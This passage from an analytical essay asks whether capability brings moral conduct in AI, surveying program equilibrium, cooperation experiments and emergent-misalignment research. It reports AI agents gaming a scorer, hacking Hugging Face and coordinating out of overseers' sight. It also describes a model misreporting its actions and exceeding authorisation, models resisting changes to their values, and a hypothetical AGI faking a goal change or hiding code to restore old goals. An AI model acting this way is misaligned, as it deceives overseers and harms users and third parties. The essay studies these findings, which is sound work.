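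An agent could also check how another will behave by reading its code. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) shows that two programs will cooperate if each is written to cooperate when it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, keeps them from waiting for each other forever. In the AXRP podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld points out that such a program can make its cooperation depend on any condition, such as signs of cooperativeness in the other program or whether that program's fifth character is an "a". It could also look for programs that cooperate unconditionally and defect against them, getting a payoff of 5 while they get 0.

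### An experiment with students

Experiments with people provide some evidence on whether intelligence leads to cooperation. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) gave students an intelligence test and invited them back two days later to play repeated games with others who had similar scores. They didn't tell the students how they had chosen the groups. The study had 792 participants, including some who played in mixed groups or in groups sorted by personality.

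In their prisoner's dilemma, each player got 48 units for mutual cooperation and 25 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, that player got 50 and the other got 12. After each round, there was a 75 per cent chance of another round with the same partner. The high-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated about equally often at first. By the end, the high-scoring groups cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time, while the low-scoring groups were still at about 40 per cent.

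Proto and colleagues think the difference came mainly from how consistently people carried out their strategies. A student who defected against a cooperative partner gained 2 units immediately but usually lost far more later, and students in the low-scoring groups were more likely to defect after a round in which both players had cooperated. The high-scoring groups were, if anything, quicker to punish a defection. Afterwards, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how strongly they agreed that they had cooperated because it was the right thing to do.

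The researchers also ran the game with only a 50 per cent chance of another round. Apart from one unusual session, both groups then had similarly low rates of cooperation. The researchers concluded that more intelligent people "are not unconditional cooperators". The payoffs help to explain this. In the longer game, a student who cooperates until their partner defects, and then always defects, can expect a total of 192 units against a partner with the same strategy, compared with 125 from defecting throughout. In the shorter game the totals are 96 and 75. Opening with cooperation is also risky, because the partner may always defect. If those are the only two strategies, the risk is worth taking when the chance that the partner is a conditional cooperator is at least 16 per cent in the longer game, or about 38 per cent in the shorter one.

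In mixed groups, cooperation rose among both the higher and the lower scorers, and their earnings converged. This suggests that the more intelligent students weren't exploiting the others. However, they didn't know which students had scored lower. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that telling players each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players trusted partners of lower ability less. In one version of another game, where players had to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they liked best.

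These results come from students, who differ far less in intelligence than a person and a machine might. The students also had equal power in the game, since anyone could punish a defector and no one could simply take the other player's money.

### Those with nothing to offer

A strong party may have no reason to cooperate with a weak one. In a long series of prisoner's dilemmas with the payoffs in the table, taking 5 once and then getting 1 in every later round is worse than getting 3 each time, so the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation. But a party that becomes strong enough to take 4 in every round by force, whatever the other does, has no selfish reason to settle for 3. Hutter describes an extreme case in which a society of programs keeps turning more matter into computers. He thinks humans outside it would soon be competing with the programs for resources and could probably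 only flee, and not for long.

Similarity offers the weak little more protection. An AGI might cooperate with a copy of itself because it expects their choices to match. It has much less reason to expect a human's choice to match its own. If it believes the human will do the same thing whatever it chooses, the first calculation applies and it defects. Animals, babies and people not yet born are even worse off because they can't make deals, retaliate or reason as the AGI does, yet most moralities protect at least some of them.

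Miller and colleagues suggest two ways in which bargaining might still help the weak. The first is for an AGI to commit itself before it becomes powerful. Their paper opens with a story about a paperclip maximiser that fears its programmers will turn it off. To reassure them, it changes its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and their wishes, and later adds the flourishing of humanity. By the time it could turn everybody into paperclips, it no longer wants to. But the AGI would have served its original goal better by only pretending to change, or by hiding a virus in its code that later restored the old goal. So people would need to be able to verify the change while they could still turn the machine off.

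Second, even the most powerful agent in the solar system might expect to meet equals from elsewhere one day, and it might treat life on Earth well to show them that it could be trusted. Its treatment of the weak would then depend on what those strangers wanted to see, and strangers looking for an ally in a war might be more impressed by ruthlessness.

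## What trained language models show about capability and moral conduct

Large language models are the most general programs people have built, and researchers have tested their moral behaviour in many ways. Developers train them in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict a huge amount of text, mostly by human authors, and gains most of its knowledge. The developer then trains it further, on example conversations or with rewards for good answers, until it acts as a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, often on a small set of examples.

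These models could refute the necessity claim, but they can hardly confirm it. A badly behaved model counts against the claim only to the extent that it is generally intelligent, and people disagree about whether any model has reached human level. A well-behaved model proves little, because its developer trained it to behave well. The claim would have better support if people repeatedly tried and failed to make capable models without scruples, or if models lost their abilities whenever they stopped behaving well.

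A defender of the claim can also say that a misbehaving model holds the right morality but acts against it, as people often do. That may be true, but such a morality offers little reassurance if a model can hold it and still lie to its users.

### Moral knowledge and moral conduct

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked which safety tests models do better on simply because they are more capable. From the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, they found the single weighted combination on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, so they used it to measure general capability. They then scored each safety test so that higher meant safer, and compared the models' ranking on it with their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 per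 cent means one is the reverse of the other.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | The model recognises moral considerations in everyday situations | 82.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | The model does little harm in text-based adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | The model doesn't just repeat the answer its user prefers | −66.8% |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5 per cent. So ETHICS scores correlated with capability about as strongly as scores on the two maths exams correlate with each other. On the two tests of conduct, the more capable models tended to do worse.

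These results fit the distinction between knowing what is right and wanting to do it, but they come from only three tests. The negative correlation on MACHIAVELLI reflects small differences in score between models. Sycophancy may have increased because developers trained the models on ratings from people, who tend to like agreement. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on the distinction between knowledge and conduct without measuring each test. The models they tested are also old and weak by 2026 standards.

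A later study, *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), compared models of different sizes from three families and found no systematic relationship between a model's size and its readiness to endorse limits on human rights. Size means the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and in one family it ranged from 8 billion to 235 billion. The researchers suspect that the differences between models come from the training data or from the methods developers use to align them. The study is limited evidence about whether more capable models behave better, because size is only a rough guide to capability and endorsing a limit on a right is not always a moral mistake.

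### Bad advice about cars

The most direct evidence on whether a model's conduct can change while its knowledge stays the same comes from an unexpected result of fine-tuning. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence to make money quickly, and argued for eradicating humanity. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment".

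Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced and extended the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They wrote thousands of questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and generated both correct and incorrect answers. Only the models trained on the incorrect answers became broadly misaligned. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

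Reinforcement learning produced the same effect. When a grading program rewarded bad advice, the reasoning model o3-mini learned to give it and became misaligned on other subjects too. This is a very rough counterpart of the cruel reward-giver in the toy case with AIXI. But AIXI would learn exactly which behaviour earned the reward, whereas o3-mini also changed its behaviour on subjects where no change was rewarded.

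The misaligned models don't behave badly all the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models trained on medical, financial or sports material. On 168 questions outside the training subject, with eight answers to each, they gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the time.

### What happens to the model's abilities

A damaged model's confused answers can look malicious, and according to Domingues and colleagues the usual tests can't always tell the difference. Many studies use fewer than ten questions and a single overall score. Domingues and colleagues built a test of 3,202 items on eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and applied it to eight models and 13 sets of training examples. For 12 of these sets, they also trained a control model on the same questions with good answers. The controls showed almost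 no misalignment, so fine-tuning itself wasn't the cause.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on claims about Brexit and a German cannabis law, then tested its abilities directly. The versions that became misaligned scored within about one percentage point of the original on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and were slightly worse at following instructions. If moral conduct and general knowledge depended closely on each other, the MMLU scores would probably have fallen further.

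That is some evidence that designers can change a finished program's goals and keep its abilities. But a multiple-choice test doesn't show that the model could pursue a bad aim competently for weeks. A model that misbehaves in a third of its answers also doesn't seem to have acquired a new final goal. It is more like a knowledgeable person with an unreliable character than like Armstrong's charity worker after his goal changed.

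In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found that the effect is less common than the early reports suggested. They confirmed it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models, each once on insecure code and once on secure code, and repeated the experiment with a second random seed. In one test, models completed the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model fine-tuned on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the same model fine-tuned on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down with a gun.

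Only two of the 12 models became clearly misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Across all the models, including GPT-4o, larger ones tended to change more, with a correlation of 0.67. If general capability protected good conduct, larger models should be harder to corrupt. But they may change more simply because they learn more from a given set of examples, good or bad.

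Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models at intervals during training. On average, a model had acquired 93 per cent of its skill at writing insecure code before any misalignment appeared elsewhere. In five of the seven cases where a model became misaligned, stopping training early would have prevented the misalignment while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill. So a model can learn to do one harmful thing well and still behave decently in other respects, at least for a while.

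Training on bad advice about cars makes some models malicious about everything, which suggests that their moral dispositions are connected. A defender of the necessity claim could see some support in this. Railton expected moral learning and general learning to be connected too. These experiments connect one kind of bad conduct with another, but the claim needs a connection between good conduct and intelligence. The change was also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless training examples to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

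### Villains in the training text

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the models using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, some of which people can interpret. One component, which they call the "toxic persona", became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

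The component seems to come from pre-training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar components in four open models. By strengthening one of these components, they could produce misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They searched a million web documents for the text most closely associated with the components and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise argues that the misaligned character is already in the model before fine-tuning. It is probably not one fixed character, since Domingues and colleagues found that models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways.

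Heylighen was right that human writing contains values as well as knowledge, but those values include the values of torturers and swindlers along with everyone else's. A model pre-trained to predict all of this writing learns to imitate all of those values, so it could act on many different moralities.

It may also give the model a preference among them. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. It gave misaligned answers only 7 per cent of the time, all in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, so it was not generally malicious even without safety training. But OpenAI had trained it to answer every request, so it would presumably help a poisoner as readily as a nurse. If the defender's morality includes not helping poisoners, this model lacked it, although it was about as knowledgeable as the version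 OpenAI sold. Its low rate of misaligned answers can't be credited to pre-training alone either, because it had also been trained to be an assistant.

### Whether capable models come to prefer the same things

A defender of the reflection version would predict that models' values become more alike as the models become more capable. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) report something like this in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They asked each question many times, with the options in both orders, because a model's answer can vary.

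To turn the choices into utilities, they assumed that a model's utility for each outcome varies randomly around an average, following a bell curve. If outcome $x$ has the average $\mu_x$ and the variance $\sigma_x^2$, the model chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

The function $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose $x$ about 76 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues looked for the averages and variances that best fitted all the choices. A good fit means that the choices come close to following a single ranking.

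The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. More capable models also had more similar utilities, even when different companies had built the models.

The models' shared values are not what most people hope for from a universal morality. More capable models tended to have preferences against coercive power, but they also had stronger preferences than less capable models against having their own values changed. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. A defender of the claim can call these temporary errors on the way to moral truth, but then the present convergence is not evidence that the models are approaching it.

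Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models become more alike because they learn from overlapping text. Students who use the same textbook will similarly give similar answers, including its mistakes. Evidence that every intelligence discovers the same moral truth would have to come from models that agree despite learning from very different material. Nobody has yet built a capable model without large amounts of human writing.

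Models also agree on questions with many equally good answers, so their agreement alone does not show that reason requires the answer they give. *The One-Word Census* (2026) put such questions to 105 models from more than 20 developers. On one question, "oak" made up 95 per cent of the replies. When models named a condiment other than ketchup, 91 per cent chose mustard. The most conformist models were assistants that major companies had trained heavily after pre-training, so some of the resemblance probably comes from that later training.

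### Doubts about the method

Other researchers question whether such choices reveal values. A model's answers can change with the wording of a question or the order of the options. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that several rankings predict a model's choices better than a single ranking does.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the models' preferences stay consistent when an option is made better or worse. If a model prefers a cure for a mild disease to a new park, for example, it should also prefer a cure for a severe disease to the park. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and 30 other outcomes. A model passed on a given comparison outcome if it never chose a better version less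 often than a worse one.

GPT-5.4 passed on only 41.3 per cent of the comparisons, the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini on 54.1 per cent, and the smallest version, Nano, on 25.3 per cent. Letting the models reason before they answered raised the scores to 58.6, 74.3 and 58.2 per cent. Mini beat the full-sized model both times, so coherence did not rise steadily with size, contrary to what the earlier study suggested. The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. Still, if a model's preferences are this unsteady, it is hard to say what they are converging on. The improvement from reasoning is more encouraging for a defender of the claim, but it only shows that reasoning makes a model's values more consistent, and consistent values can still be bad.

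Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, accept that the rankings are coherent. They reproduced the rankings in seven models and correctly predicted about 94 per cent of the choices they had set aside for checking. But they question whether a model acts to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. To test this, they asked each model to write a competition entry, which was an essay, a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure or a translation. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving lives in a given country. The model had ranked this outcome near the top in one version of the task and near the bottom in the other. Three other models judged the entries without knowing which version each came from.

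The entries for preferred outcomes won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write both better and worse than this. Entries won 76.8 per cent of the time when the prompt also urged the model to try hard. When the sponsor would fund something plainly harmful, the entry won only 40.5 per cent of the time against one with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this last effect may well come from that training.

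A ranking a model gives when asked is therefore poor evidence of a motive. This weakens the case that capable models are converging on shared goals, moral or otherwise. It equally weakens the case that GPT-4o was willing to sacrifice Americans, which leaves that result as little evidence against the necessity claim.

### Two failures in 2026

More recent evidence comes from models that act on their own for long periods. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three outside researchers worked at OpenAI for six days, and their conclusions appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, says in a summary that about 1,200 agents were involved in a shared message board that nobody had authorised.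 During a cybersecurity test, agents worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept cheating.

At least one of the agents judged another's activity to be malicious and refused to take part, according to a passage of the report that a reader quotes in the LessWrong discussion of the summary. So an agent in that situation could recognise that something was morally wrong, but this wasn't enough to stop the attack. It would be useful to know how many of the others made the same judgement and carried on, and how many never considered the question. Agents of the first kind would count against the idea that moral knowledge is enough to motivate moral action, and agents of the second kind would count against the idea that capable agents will notice what matters morally.

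The causes are also unclear. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs that rewarded it. If so, the agents' conduct followed their rewards, much as AIXI's does; otherwise, some other feature of their training or situation was responsible. Neither answer would support the necessity claim, because the agents behaved this way despite being highly skilled.

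In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model was better at complex tasks and less likely to give up before finishing them.

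This evidence concerns one model, and the public knows about the tests mainly through a newspaper's report of what the company said. Staying within authorised limits is also closer to obedience than to morality, since a good person sometimes exceeds their instructions. Misreporting one's own actions is more plainly a moral fault. Even so, the model's conduct got worse as its ability improved, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the two rise together.

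Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that "there's a trade-off" in anything involving safety and alignment. An agent that works around every obstacle will finish more tasks, but some obstacles are meant to stop it. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that the company will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. OpenAI evidently expects to change the model's behaviour without rebuilding its knowledge from scratch.
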